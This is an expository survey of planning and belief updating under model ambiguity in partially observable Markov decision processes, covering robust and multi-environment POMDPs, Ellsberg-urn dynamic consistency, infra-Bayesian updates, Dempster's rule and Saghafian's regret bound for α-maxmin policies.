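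Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues (2024), in *Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs*, avoid planning over beliefs. They want the agent to reach a goal at the lowest worst-case expected cost when each transition probability lies in a known interval. Nature can choose new probabilities within these intervals at every step, and its choices for different state-action pairs are independent. Their framework alternates between computing a finite-state controller for one POMDP in the ambiguity set and finding another POMDP in the set on which that controller does badly.

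Their algorithm, RFSCNet, does this with a recurrent neural network, which can learn for itself what to remember from the history:

1. It computes an approximately optimal policy for the current POMDP, and simulates it to collect histories and the actions taken.
2. It trains the network to imitate those actions, and extracts a finite-state controller from the network.
3. It computes the controller's exact worst-case cost on the robust POMDP.
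4. It uses a linear program to select a new POMDP that is unfavourable to this controller, and returns to the first step.

The user can test the network only by simulation, but can calculate the extracted controller's worst-case cost. This gives the user a guarantee even though a neural network produced the policy.

But the alternation may fail to improve the policy. In the earlier example, the state is certainly B after the black signal. If $q$ is 0.9, the best reply is $b$. Nature then changes $q$ to 0.1, for which the best reply is $a$, and then returns to 0.9. An agent that always gives the exact best reply alternates between policies that guarantee 20 and 10, and never finds the mixture that guarantees 66⅔.

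Galesloot and colleagues state that their framework converges, though only to a local optimum, if each new controller improves on the last and each new POMDP represents the controller's true worst case. They cannot guarantee that each new controller improves with RFSCNet. The algorithm keeps training the same network from round to round and saves the best controller it has found, so a worse one from a later round does not replace it.

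On four benchmarks, RFSCNet was competitive with the earlier method of Cubuktepe and colleagues and sometimes better. With that method, the user must fix the size of the controller's memory in advance, and a larger memory can worsen the results because it adds variables to an already difficult optimisation. Galesloot and colleagues also compared RFSCNet with versions trained on a fixed POMDP or on random ones from the ambiguity set, and found that training on unfavourable POMDPs made the policy more robust.

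### Planning against a fixed list of models

None of these methods fits well when several experts each supply a complete model. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* gives the example of ecologists who disagree about how to protect an endangered bird. One of them may be right, but letting nature change models at each step, or combine one expert's figures for one state with another's for the next, means planning for a world that none of them believes in.

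A multi-environment POMDP is a finite list of POMDPs with the same states, actions and observations. Nature picks one at the start, and the agent wants the policy with the highest worst-case value over the list. To solve it, one adds the environment's label to the hidden state, as in the Bayesian construction. But there is no prior over the labels, so nature picks the initial belief from all distributions over them.

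This removes the difficulty with convexity, because the enlarged problem has the convex value function of an ordinary POMDP. Nature chooses the lowest point of this function, which is the prior least favourable to the agent. A linear program can find this point together with the agent's best mixture of plans. For longer problems, *Multi-Environment POMDPs* combines the linear program with heuristic search value iteration. In experiments on standard benchmarks extended to several environments, the method computed robust policies but took more computing time than a simple planner that ignores robustness.

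The rewards can also differ between environments, so the experts have to use the same scale. If one expert's scale gives much larger numbers for losses, that expert's environment will dominate the worst case.

Letting rewards differ between environments also makes it possible to minimise the largest regret. An engineer can first solve each POMDP separately, then subtract its best value from the agent's first reward in that environment. The worst-case total is then the negative of the largest regret, so the policy that maximises this total minimises the largest regret. In the two-door example, applying this method to the policies of walking away and three in a row gives the mixture found earlier.

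### What no algorithm can decide

Some tasks have no natural reward. A self-driving car may have to reach its destination without ever hitting an obstacle, and a controller may have to keep returning a machine to a safe state. Such requirements belong to a broad class of conditions on infinite paths called ω-regular objectives. *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, 2026) studies how hard it is to plan for these objectives when nature can choose again at every step.

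Latha and colleagues assume that the possible probabilities for each state and action form a polytope, a shape with finitely many corners, and that each polytope is independent of the others. Nature then needs only one move for each corner, because randomising between corners reproduces every point inside. This turns the robust POMDP into a finite partially observable game. They also construct the harder reverse translation, from games to robust POMDPs. Both translations are linear in the size of the model, so known results about the difficulty of these games carry over to robust POMDPs.

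The table shows the results for the task of reaching a target state. EXPTIME-complete problems can be solved, but the worst-case time grows exponentially with the problem's size. For undecidable problems, no algorithm gives the right answer in every case.

| Can the agent reach the target … | Both players see the state | Only nature sees the state | Neither player fully sees the state |
|---|---|---|---|
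| on every possible path? | Linear time | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| with probability 1? | Linear time | EXPTIME-complete | Open |
| with probability as close to 1 as desired? | Linear time | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| with at least a given probability? | In NP and coNP | Undecidable | Undecidable |

The problem is somewhat easier when the goal is to avoid a bad state forever. The first three questions are then EXPTIME-complete whenever the agent has only a partial view, but the last is still undecidable.

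Most of this difficulty is already present in ordinary POMDPs. As Galesloot and colleagues note, finding a policy that reaches a goal at the lowest expected cost is undecidable even when the probabilities are known. They restrict the search to finite-state controllers, which makes the problem more manageable but may miss a better policy that needs more memory. A finite horizon or discounting also helps. But the robust problem can't be easier than the ordinary one in general, because an ordinary POMDP is a robust POMDP with a single model.

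### A dented blade or a changing wind

The choice between these assumptions depends on what causes the uncertainty. Bovy and colleagues use the example of a delivery drone that only has estimates of its own position. If one of its blades is dented, it drifts with an unknown probability that stays the same for the whole flight, so full stickiness fits. If wind causes the drift, the probability changes during the flight, and zero stickiness fits better. A city that tries out positions for the monitors in its no-fly zones and later makes them permanent creates an intermediate case, because the probability of detection can vary at first and then becomes fixed.

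The engineer should also ask whether the cause can react to the agent's action. The wind doesn't react to the drone's steering, so nature should move first, but a person trying to intercept the drone might well react to its movements. It also matters whether the unknown probabilities are connected. A dented blade affects the drone in much the same way over every street, but a rectangular ambiguity set would allow it to pull the drone left over one street and right over the next.

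If the engineer can't answer these questions, the cautious choice is to assume that nature can choose again at every step, after seeing each action, since a guarantee against such a nature also holds in the other cases. With the dented blade, the first few minutes of flight reveal a good deal about a fixed drift, but a planner that makes this assumption won't use them to predict the rest of the flight.

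## Updating an incomplete belief and keeping to a plan

A worst-case planner can fix its whole policy before it acts, but an agent that replans as it goes must update its belief after each observation. If the agent has a single known model, it can update by Bayes' rule, and the plan that was best at the start is still best after every observation. This property is called dynamic consistency. An agent with a set of models can lose it, and abandon its own plan, if it extends the method in the obvious way by applying Bayes' rule to each model.

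### A message that reverses a choice

Another of Ellsberg's urns shows the problem. It holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Let $q$ be the probability that a ball drawn from the urn is black. It can be anything from 0 to 2/3, and the probability of yellow is $2/3-q$. The agent chooses between a bet that pays 1 if the ball is black or yellow and one that pays 1 if it is red or yellow.

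The bet on "black or yellow" is worth 2/3 whatever $q$ is. The bet on "red or yellow" is worth $1-q$, which could be as low as 1/3. A maxmin agent therefore chooses "black or yellow".

Now the agent learns that the ball is not yellow. If it updates every distribution by Bayes' rule, the probability of red becomes $\frac{1/3}{1/3+q}$, which lies between 1/3 and 1, and the probability of black lies between 0 and 2/3. The agent's bet now pays only on black, so its worst-case value is 0. The other bet now pays only on red and is worth at least 1/3, so the agent wants to swap.

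Both bets pay 1 on yellow, so an agent that will swap whenever the ball is not yellow has in effect held "red or yellow" from the start. Its guarantee is 1/3 instead of 2/3, and it should be willing to pay up to 1/3 to avoid hearing the message. A Bayesian with a definite $q$ has no reason to swap, because both before and after the message it prefers the bet that includes black exactly when $q$ is above 1/3. The maxmin agent swaps because the worst case that decides its choice changes from an urn with 60 black balls to an urn with none, even though an urn with none would have made the message unlikely.

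Mixing the worst case with the best does not remove the difficulty. Giang (2012), in *Dynamic consistency and decision making under vacuous belief*, studies agents that know nothing about which state holds. He asks when an agent can fold back a decision tree, meaning that it values the last branches first and replaces each with a single number, as the Bellman equation does. For example, an agent that weights the worst and best cases equally (α = 1/2) values a prospect that pays 0 or 1 at 0.5 when it considers the prospect all at once. If the agent will first learn either that the payoff is 0 or that it is still undecided, the undecided branch is worth 0.5, so folding back gives the average of 0 and 0.5, or 0.25. If it will instead first learn either that the payoff is 1 or that it is still undecided, folding back gives 0.75.

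Giang proves that, under some regularity conditions, only one family of rules passes this test. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the agent fixes a number $a$ in that range. A prospect whose outcomes all lie below $a$ is worth its best outcome, one whose outcomes all lie above $a$ is worth its worst, and any other prospect is worth $a$. Setting $a=0$ gives pure worst-case evaluation, and $a=1$ gives pure best-case evaluation. For any other $a$, the value of a prospect with outcomes on both sides of $a$ doesn't depend on how far they extend in either direction, which makes these rules hard to recommend.

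Worst-case evaluation passes Giang's test but fails on the urn because the agent in the urn example knows the share of red balls and so is not completely ignorant. This knowledge links the probability of receiving the message to the agent's probabilities after receiving it.

### Enlarging the set, or binding the agent

*Recursive Multiple-Priors*, by Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider (2003), proposed that the agent use a rectangular set, in which nature's choice at one step does not restrict its choice at another. Any set can be enlarged to make it rectangular. In the urn, the probability $r$ that the ball is not yellow lies between 1/3 and 1, and so does the probability $c$ of red given that it is not yellow. In the original set, $q$ determines both, whereas the rectangular set allows every combination of $r$ and $c$.

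The bet on "black or yellow" is now worth $1-rc$. With $r=c=1$ this is 0, because nature assumes 60 black balls when it decides whether the ball is yellow and no black balls when it decides whether the ball is red. The bet on "red or yellow" is still worth at least 1/3, so the agent chooses it at the start and keeps it after the message.

This agent is consistent, but it no longer knows that the probability of red is 1/3, which was the one fact it had. That probability is now $rc$, which can be anything from 1/9 to 1, so a simple bet on red is worth 1/9 instead of 1/3. How much the set is enlarged also depends on what the agent expects to learn. If it expects to learn only whether the ball is red, the original set is already rectangular and isn't enlarged. A rectangular set therefore suits the drone in a changing wind better than an urn whose contents stay the same.

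Another remedy is for the agent to work out the best complete plan at the start, including what to do after each message, and commit to carrying it out without reconsidering. With the urn, it keeps "black or yellow" and its guarantee of 2/3. Several of the methods in the last section produce plans of this kind. But the agent must decide in advance what to do after every possible history, and it has no updated belief from which to replan if something goes wrong. An agent that cannot commit can still foresee that it will swap and treat its future behaviour as a constraint when it plans, but with the urn this guarantees it only 1/3.

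### Keeping the value of what did not happen

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who writes as Diffractor, developed infra-Bayesianism for agents whose hypotheses cannot describe the world exactly. Their update lets the agent replan after each observation and still arrive at the original plan. adamShimi (2021) explains in *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* that updating each distribution separately loses information about which distributions predicted the observation well and makes the agent dynamically inconsistent.

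To correct both, the theory adds two numbers to each probability distribution $\mu$. The result is an a-measure, short for affine measure, written $(\lambda\mu,b)$. The scale $\lambda\ge0$ records how much weight the distribution still has, and the offset $b\ge0$ records value from branches that the agent has ruled out. An a-measure gives a payoff function $f$ the value

$$\lambda\,\mathbb E_\mu[f]+b$$

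An infradistribution is a set of a-measures, and the agent values $f$ at the lowest result over the set. The full definition requires the set to be closed and convex, and to include everything that could be added without lowering the value of any payoff function. Two sets that always give the same values then count as the same infradistribution. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and a sure payoff of 0 or 1 must have exactly that value. Equivalently, an infradistribution is a rule for valuing payoff functions that is continuous, never falls when payoffs rise, and is concave where an ordinary expectation is linear. (The original theory also allows partly negative measures, but these matter only in intermediate steps.)

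Let $L$ be 1 on the histories that agree with the observation and 0 elsewhere, and let $g$ be the payoff that the agent's plan gives on the other histories. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write the update as

$$(\lambda\mu,\,b)\;\mapsto\;\big(\lambda\mu L,\;\; b+\lambda\,\mathbb E_\mu[(1-L)g]\big)$$

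The first part keeps only the probability of histories that are still possible, without rescaling it to sum to 1. The second part adds the expected payoff from the histories that the observation has ruled out. The agent then subtracts a constant from every offset and divides everything by another constant, so that sure payoffs of 0 and 1 are again valued at 0 and 1. This step does not affect how the agent ranks its options.

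In the urn, each composition starts with scale 1 and offset 0. When the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, the offset becomes $2/3-q$, because both bets would have paid 1 on yellow. Three compositions illustrate the result:

| Black balls | Weight on red | Weight on black | Offset | Value of the bet on black | Value of the bet on red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
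| 30 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 60 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The worst-case value is 2/3 for black and 1/3 for red, as it was before the message, so the agent keeps its bet. With the scale but without the offsets, the worst-case value would be 0 for black and 1/3 for red, so the agent would still swap.

In the general case, let $f$ be the payoff of a continuation. After the update, an a-measure gives this continuation the value $\lambda\,\mathbb E_\mu[Lf+(1-L)g]+b$. The original a-measure gave the same value to the complete plan that yields $f$ if the observation occurs and $g$ otherwise. The lowest value over the set is therefore also unchanged, so the agent ranks continuations exactly as it ranked the corresponding plans at the start.

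Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, give an example in which only the offset matters. The agent sees a fair coin land and says "heads" or "tails". In the COPY environment, it gets 1 for matching the coin and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says, but if the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for "heads". Among deterministic policies, always saying "tails" is best because it guarantees an expected reward of 0.5, while matching the coin guarantees only 0.25.

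Suppose the coin lands heads. This had probability one half in both environments, so the agent has learned nothing about which one it is in. Either answer could earn 0 or 1, and updating each environment separately leaves the agent indifferent. But the tails branch would have contributed 0.5 to the expected reward in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. If the agent adds these amounts to half the reward for its answer, saying "heads" is worth 1 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" is worth 0.5 and 0.75. The agent therefore says "tails", which has the better worst case, as planned.

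If the set contains only one distribution, normalising removes the offset and divides by the probability of the observation, which gives Bayes' rule. Aryal and colleagues also use the fact that the update is linear, so it turns corners of the set into corners and never creates new ones. In the urn example, the agent only has to update two compositions, the one with no black balls and the one with 60. In a POMDP with a finite list of models, it can keep one unnormalised belief state and one offset for each model. At α = 1, this also determines which filter to use, which Saghafian's recursion does not specify.

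Gilboa and Schmeidler had already described an equivalent update in 1993, in terms of preferences among options. The newer work adds the connection with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards how to act.

### The price of the offset

The offset depends on the agent's payoffs in branches that did not occur. If both bets pay $y$ on yellow instead of 1, the bet that includes black has a worst-case value of $2y/3$ and the one that includes red has 1/3, so the agent prefers black if $y$ is above one half and red if it is below. After the message, yellow is impossible, so neither bet can pay $y$, but the updated agent's choice still depends on $y$.

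Any update that keeps the agent to its plan must have this property. The maxmin agent plans to bet on black if yellow pays 1 and on red if yellow pays 0. Once it learns that the ball is not yellow, the two cases differ only in a payoff it can no longer receive. A rule that ignores that payoff must make the same choice in both cases, so it breaks one of the plans. The agent can use such a rule and keep to its plans only if it changes its initial ranking, as the rectangular set does.

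The updated belief therefore depends on the agent's goals, so other agents could not share it as a description of the world. Two agents with the same initial set and the same observations can end up with different infradistributions if their payoff functions differ. An agent whose goals change cannot simply reuse its old belief with a new payoff function.

The offset also takes work to compute, because the agent needs to know what it would have done, and what reward it would have received, in every branch it has ruled out. It can then carry the result forward as a single number for each model, but, as adamShimi notes, the update does not include a method for computing that number. In a long POMDP, this may be as hard as making the original plan.

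### Beliefs about policies

In infra-Bayesianism, a belief function assigns each policy a set of a-measures over histories. It differs from both a belief state and a Dempster–Shafer belief function.

Diffractor and Vanessa use a belief function instead of a set of environments because a set of environments contains redundant information. Suppose one environment always shows 0 and another always shows 1. A third environment that shows 0 after one action and 1 after the other adds nothing, because both results were already possible whatever the agent does. No policy could reveal whether the third environment is in the set, and the belief function is the same with or without it.

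Belief functions in this sense can be causal, acausal or pseudocausal. With a causal belief function, nature chooses an environment that responds only to the actions the agent takes, as in all the POMDPs so far. With an acausal one, what happens can depend on the whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise. With a pseudocausal one, nature chooses among complete histories without seeing the policy, but gains nothing from a history in which the agent's actions contradict its policy. The agent can therefore prevent some bad histories by adopting a policy of acting differently in them.

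Newcomb's problem is pseudocausal. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. The opaque box contains $1 million if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and is empty otherwise. Kosoy and Appel turn this into a causal problem by building each possible prediction into a separate environment. If the agent contradicts the prediction, it gets an enormous reward, which they call Nirvana. The agent judges each policy by its worst-case environment, which is always the one with the correct prediction because the other gives Nirvana. Taking one box is then worth $1 million and taking both is worth $1,000.

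The trick works less well if a mistaken prediction keeps the agent out of the situation where it could prove the predictor wrong. In the Parfit's hitchhiker problem, a driver rescues a traveller stranded in the desert only if he expects the traveller to pay him afterwards. If he wrongly expects the traveller not to pay, he leaves the traveller there, and the traveller never gets a chance to pay.

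An acausal belief function handles this case directly. Suppose the driver judges correctly 99 per cent of the time, and the traveller values dying at 0, surviving and paying at 0.4, and surviving without paying at 0.5. A policy of paying is worth 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396, and one of not paying is worth 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. After the rescue, the weight on survival is still 0.99 if the policy is to pay and 0.01 if it is not, so the traveller still pays after updating.

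### Dempster's rule, likelihood and dilation

Dempster–Shafer theory updates beliefs with Dempster's rule. The agent removes from each set the outcomes that the observation rules out, discards any set that is now empty, and rescales the remaining masses to add up to 1. For the urn, {red} has a mass of 1/3 and {black, yellow} has a mass of 2/3. After "not yellow", the mass of 2/3 moves to {black}, so the agent gives red a probability of exactly 1/3 and black exactly 2/3.

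The agent therefore keeps its bet on "black or yellow", but only by treating all 60 uncertain balls as black. If yellow pays nothing, the maxmin agent starts by preferring red, and Dempster's rule makes it switch to black. Updating every distribution has the opposite pattern:

| Update | Choice if yellow pays 1 (plan: black) | Choice if yellow pays 0 (plan: red) |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule on every distribution | Red | Red |
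| Dempster's rule | Black | Black |
| Infra-Bayesian update | Black | Red |

Gilboa and Schmeidler showed in 1993 that, for Dempster–Shafer belief functions, Dempster's rule is a form of maximum-likelihood updating. The agent keeps only the distributions that gave the observation the highest probability and applies Bayes' rule to those. A milder version keeps every distribution that gave the observation at least a fraction $\tau$ of the highest probability. In the urn, black then has a worst-case probability of $1-1/(3\tau)$ for $\tau$ above 1/3. The agent therefore bets on black only if $\tau$ exceeds one half, and nothing about the urn determines what $\tau$ should be.

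Dempster's rule always gives bounds at least as tight as those from updating every distribution. Radzvilas, Peden and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison of imprecise Bayesianism and Dempster–Shafer theory*, tested whether tighter bounds lead to better decisions. For 1,000 rounds, their simulated agents watched tosses of a coin with unknown bias and could bet on every fifth toss at randomly chosen odds. The benchmark was a Bayesian agent that initially treated every bias as equally likely.

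Earlier simulations by the same group had found that agents with wide sets of priors learn more slowly and bet worse than this Bayesian. Suppose a coin lands heads in three of four tosses. The Bayesian then gives heads a probability of 0.67, while an agent that started with every beta prior of the same total strength as the Bayesian's has probabilities from 0.50 to 0.83. If a bet on heads costs 0.6 and pays 1, the Bayesian accepts it, but a maxmin agent declines because its lowest probability is 0.50. Radzvilas and colleagues found that switching to Dempster's rule did not, by itself, remove the disadvantage. The result concerns short-run betting on independent tosses, where the flat prior is a sensible choice, so it is weak evidence about problems in which no prior has much support.

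Updating every distribution can also make an agent less certain, whatever it observes. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman analysed this effect, called dilation, in 1993. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and independently draws a ball from an urn of black and yellow balls, where the share $p$ of black balls is unknown. The agent learns only whether the results match, where heads matches black and tails matches yellow. If they match, the probability of heads becomes $p$, and if they don't, it becomes $1-p$. Since $p$ could be anything from 0 to 1, the agent's probability of heads widens from exactly one half to that whole range in both cases.

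A maxmin agent that owns a ticket paying 1 on heads would refuse to sell it for 0.45 before the message, but would sell it for almost nothing after either answer. Keeping only the most likely values of $p$ does not help, because a match has probability one half for every $p$. The infra-Bayesian update helps because, if the agent plans to keep the ticket whatever the answer, the values from the two branches always add up to 0.5. Raising $p$ lowers one value by exactly as much as it raises the other.

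### Replacing a model that fails a test

An agent may also depart from Bayes' rule because its models turn out to be bad. Weinstein (2012), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, describes someone who believes that a coin is fair and sees 100 heads in a row. Under Bayes' rule, this person must keep giving the next toss even odds. A prior over all possible biases would solve this problem, but it would not help with a coin that strictly alternates between heads and tails. Weinstein argues that listing every pattern in advance would be like making a chess player choose a complete strategy before the first move.

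Changing models makes an agent inconsistent. Weinstein measures this inconsistency by the size of a Dutch book, a set of bets that the agent accepts and that together lose money whatever happens. He shows that following Bayes' rule, being dynamically consistent and being immune to Dutch books are equivalent for an agent that holds a single distribution at each point and gives every sequence positive probability.

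Suppose an agent starts out believing that a coin is fair, but will switch to a probability of 0.9 for heads if the first five tosses are all heads. Before the first toss, it agrees with a bookmaker that after five heads it will pay $50 for a ticket worth $100 if the sixth toss is tails. After five heads, it thinks the ticket is worth only $10 and sells it back for that amount, losing $40. The bookmaker can also offer, before the first toss, a fair side bet that pays the agent $38.75 after five heads and costs it $1.25 otherwise. With both bets, the agent loses $1.25 whatever happens.

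The loss is small because the agent thought five heads unlikely. Weinstein proves that the sure loss is at most the probability, under the initial model, that the agent will ever change models, multiplied by the most it can gain or lose on bets made after a change. The proof uses the initial model to calculate the expected value of every bet. Bets made before any change have a non-negative expected value because the agent accepted them under that model. Bets made after a change matter only if a change occurs, so their expected loss is within this bound. A sure loss cannot exceed the expected loss, so it is within the bound too. With a 5 per cent chance of a change and no more than $100 at stake afterwards, the sure loss is at most $5.

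The relevant probability is the chance that the agent will ever change models. An agent that tests for many patterns, each at the 5 per cent level, may be almost certain to reject a correct model eventually. Weinstein proposes that the agent announce in advance which future observations would lead it to reject the model, and keep the total probability of these rejections within a fixed limit. He criticises an earlier theory by Pietro Ortoleva on similar grounds. That theory has the agent abandon Bayes' rule only after events below some probability threshold, but the threshold can be close to 1, so the theory barely restricts how the agent updates.

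The two-door agent that considered only accuracies of 0.85 and 0.95 could use such a test. The probability of fewer than 75 correct signals out of 100 is below 1 per cent under either model, but about 98 per cent if the true accuracy is 0.65. The agent would almost certainly discover that something was wrong instead of losing 12.15 in every round, while risking only a small sure loss. But the bound covers only inconsistency and does not guarantee that the replacement model will be any better.

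### Whether nature must stand by its earlier distortions

Hansen and Sargent faced a similar choice when they extended their multiplier preferences to problems with hidden states. These preferences judge a plan by its worst case over distortions of one reference model, with a penalty that grows with the size of the distortion. In a 2005 paper, nature chooses all its distortions at the start, while in a 2007 paper it can choose again at each step.

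Without commitment, the agent updates its belief state $b$ with the ordinary filter for the reference model. In one version of the recursion, it first computes a cautious value for the future from each hidden state:

$$C_t(s,a)=-\frac1{\lambda_1}\ln\sum_{s',o}T(s,a,s')\,O(s',a,o)\,e^{-\lambda_1\gamma V_{t-1}(b^{a,o})}$$

It then allows for doubt about the hidden state itself:

$$V_t(b)=\max_a\Big\{-\frac1{\lambda_2}\ln\sum_s b(s)\,e^{-\lambda_2[R(s,a)+C_t(s,a)]}\Big\}$$

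The parameter $\lambda_1$ measures the agent's doubt about the transitions and observations, and $\lambda_2$ measures its doubt about the current belief state. The agent can therefore trust its sensors more than its forecasts, or the reverse. Nature's distortion of the current state lasts one step, and the agent then starts again from the undistorted filter.

With commitment, nature has to keep to its original story, and earlier distortions affect the agent's later beliefs. Without discounting and with a single $\lambda$, the agent can track an unnormalised distribution $\sigma$ over hidden states:

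$$\sigma'(s')=O(s',a,o)\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,e^{-\lambda R(s,a)}\,\sigma(s)$$

This is Bayes' rule with an extra factor that gives more weight to states in which the agent has earned less. The agent chooses actions with the recursion

$$J_t(\sigma)=\min_a\sum_o J_{t-1}(\sigma^{a,o}),\qquad J_0(\sigma)=\sum_s\sigma(s)$$

where $\sigma^{a,o}$ is the updated distribution and the value of the problem is $-\frac1\lambda\ln J$.

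Suppose a machine is equally likely to be in good or bad condition, and running it for a day earns 10 in good condition and 0 in bad. The agent sees neither the condition nor the earnings. With $\lambda=0.1$, the agent with commitment gives the bad condition a weight of 0.73 the next day, although it has learned nothing. The agent without commitment returns to a weight of 0.5. In the two-door example, the two filters agree because listening costs 1 whichever door hides the prize.

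Like the infra-Bayesian update, the version with commitment keeps the agent to its original plan and makes the agent's belief depend on its rewards. The version without commitment has a more familiar belief state and is easier to combine with existing filters. But like a rectangular set, it lets nature use assumptions about the hidden state at one step that conflict with those it used earlier.

### Should a plan bind the agent that made it?

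An agent that reverses its plans does worse by its own initial standard, and may even pay to avoid free, accurate information. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argued in 2009 that such behaviour counts against ambiguity aversion, and that Ellsberg's subjects were making a mistake. For learning algorithms, Kosoy instead accepts ambiguity aversion and concludes that the agent should keep to its plans. Designers prove performance guarantees from the agent's starting point, so an agent that later departs from its plan may lose the guarantee.

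Critics reply that, after an observation, only what can still happen should affect the decision. The agent initially preferred "black or yellow" because extra yellow balls would make up for any shortage of black ones. The message removes this hedge, and an agent that now prefers red is responding to a real change in its situation.

A variant of the two-door example makes this objection vivid. The sensor has an accuracy of either 0.85 or 0.65, and the agent receives two free signals from it. If they disagree, a warranty pays 50 and the problem ends. If they agree, the agent can open the door they point to or walk away. The values at the start are:

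| Plan if the signals agree | Accuracy 0.85 | Accuracy 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Open the door | 17.7 | 14.7 |
| Walk away | 12.8 | 22.8 |

A maxmin agent plans to open the door, but if the signals agree and the sensor is the weaker one, opening has an expected payoff of −14.7, while walking away gives 0. An agent that keeps to its plan still opens the door because the warranty would have paid more often with the weaker sensor, even though the warranty is worthless once the signals agree.

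Evidence cannot settle this disagreement, because both agents have the same initial set and the same observations. They disagree about whether a worst-case guarantee should cover the whole problem or only what remains of it. An engineer who must guarantee the agent's overall performance and trusts the initial set has good reason to choose an update that preserves the plan. The case is weaker if the agent has since discovered a possibility that it left out at the start, because it chose the plan with less understanding of the problem. Kosoy, too, accepts that an agent may sometimes have reason to trust its later reasoning over its earlier reasoning.

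## How much an α-maxmin policy can lose

When α is below 1, the agent's expected reward is no longer guaranteed to be at least the computed value, as it is under maxmin, because part of that value comes from the best case. Saghafian instead bounds the agent's regret, which is the difference in expected reward between the best policy for the true model and the policy from his α-weighted recursion. He shows that this regret is small if the models in the ambiguity set are close enough together.

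### Measuring the spread of the models

The measure of closeness is called ε-tightness. An ambiguity set is ε-tight if, for any two of its models $m$ and $m'$, and for every state $s$, action $a$, next state $s'$ and observation $o$,

$$\big|T_m(s,a,s')\,O_m(s',a,o)-T_{m'}(s,a,s')\,O_{m'}(s',a,o)\big|\le\varepsilon$$

Each product is the probability of reaching $s'$ and then observing $o$, so ε limits how much the models can differ on the probability of any single outcome. The two sensors in the two-door example form a 0.20-tight set. A set of a thousand sensors with accuracies between 0.65 and 0.85 would be just as tight, because tightness does not depend on the number of models.

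Let $n$ be the number of states, $k$ the number of observations, β the discount factor and $g$ the largest absolute reward, and suppose there is no terminal reward. Write $\pi_\alpha$ for the policy that the recursion produces. The theorem states that, for every model $m$ in the set, every starting belief $b$ and every pessimism level, the loss over $t$ steps satisfies

$$V^*_{m}(b)-V^{\pi_\alpha}_{m}(b)\;\le\;\frac{3\,\bar\xi\,\beta(3-\beta)(1-\beta^t)\,g}{(1-\beta)^3},\qquad \bar\xi=\min\Big\{nk\varepsilon,\ \frac{3(1-\beta)}{3-\beta}\Big\}$$

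The proof uses four lemmas, the first two of which concern a single observation. For the same belief and action, two models' observation probabilities differ by at most $nk\varepsilon$ in total, because there are $nk$ outcomes and the probability of each differs by at most ε. If the model is the same but the beliefs differ, the observation probabilities differ by no more than the beliefs do.

The third lemma compares the values of the same actions from two different beliefs. They differ by at most $g/(1-\beta)^2$ times the distance between the beliefs. (One factor of $1/(1-\beta)$ is unnecessary. The value of a fixed plan is linear in the belief, and its value from any state is at most $g/(1-\beta)$.)

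The fourth lemma compares a fixed policy's value under the true model with the value that the α-weighted recursion assigns to it. At each step the recursion may use another model, which changes both the observation probabilities and the next belief. Adding up the resulting errors over time gives one third of the theorem's bound.

The rest of the argument can follow the proof of the coupling bound for a single wrong model, with the recursion replacing the wrong model. This argument uses the fourth lemma only twice, so it gives a factor of two instead of the theorem's three.

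### From a tolerated loss to a required tightness

A corollary turns the theorem around. If the agent can tolerate a loss of $\delta$ over $t$ steps, it is enough that

$$\varepsilon\le\frac{(1-\beta)^3\,\delta}{3nk\,\beta(3-\beta)(1-\beta^t)\,g}$$

A designer could in principle use this bound to decide how much data to collect before relying on the policy, but the amount required is very large. With two states, two observations, β = 0.9 and an infinite horizon, the bound on the loss is $22{,}680\,\varepsilon g$, where $g$ is the largest reward from a single step. Guaranteeing a loss of at most $g$ therefore requires ε to be below 0.000044. If the only unknown were the accuracy of a sensor that is right about 85 per cent of the time, a 95 per cent confidence interval that narrow would take about a billion trial signals.

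At β = 0.9 no policy can lose more than $20g$, so the theorem's bound is informative only when ε is below about 0.0009. For wider sets, the bound keeps growing until the cap in $\bar\xi$ stops it at $810g$.

The table compares the theorem's bound with the coupling bound for an agent that ignores the ambiguity and uses any one model from the set to plan and filter. The total variation distance between two models is at most $nk\varepsilon/2$, so both bounds can be written in terms of ε. All entries are multiples of $g$, for two states, two observations and an infinite horizon.

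| Discount factor | Largest possible loss | Saghafian's bound, before the cap | Bound for trusting one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 120ε | 16ε |
| 0.9 | 20 | 22,680ε | 720ε |
| 0.99 | 200 | 23.9 million × ε | 79,200ε |

The agent that trusts one model has the better guarantee in every row. This does not mean it performs better, because both bounds may be far above the actual losses. But the theorem gives no reason to prefer α-weighted planning to a best guess. It also can't help anyone choose α, because α does not appear in the bound.

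Saghafian calls the bound tight because it goes to zero with ε. The loss therefore disappears as the models converge, which is useful to know about a policy that takes the best case into account. But a bound is usually called tight when some problem attains it, or nearly attains it. Any multiple of ε, however large, goes to zero with ε, so the limit doesn't show how close the bound is to the worst actual loss.

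### Whose beliefs the guarantee assumes

The policy $\pi_\alpha$ gives an action for each belief, so its reward depends on how the agent updates its beliefs. Saghafian defines the value in the theorem as the reward from following the policy when $m$ is the true model and the belief is $b$. His Bellman equation for a known model updates beliefs with that model's filter. If the theorem's value is computed the same way, the theorem covers an agent that plans without knowing the true model but updates its beliefs with the true model's filter. Demirci and colleagues call this case "policy transfer", and it is the easier of their two cases.

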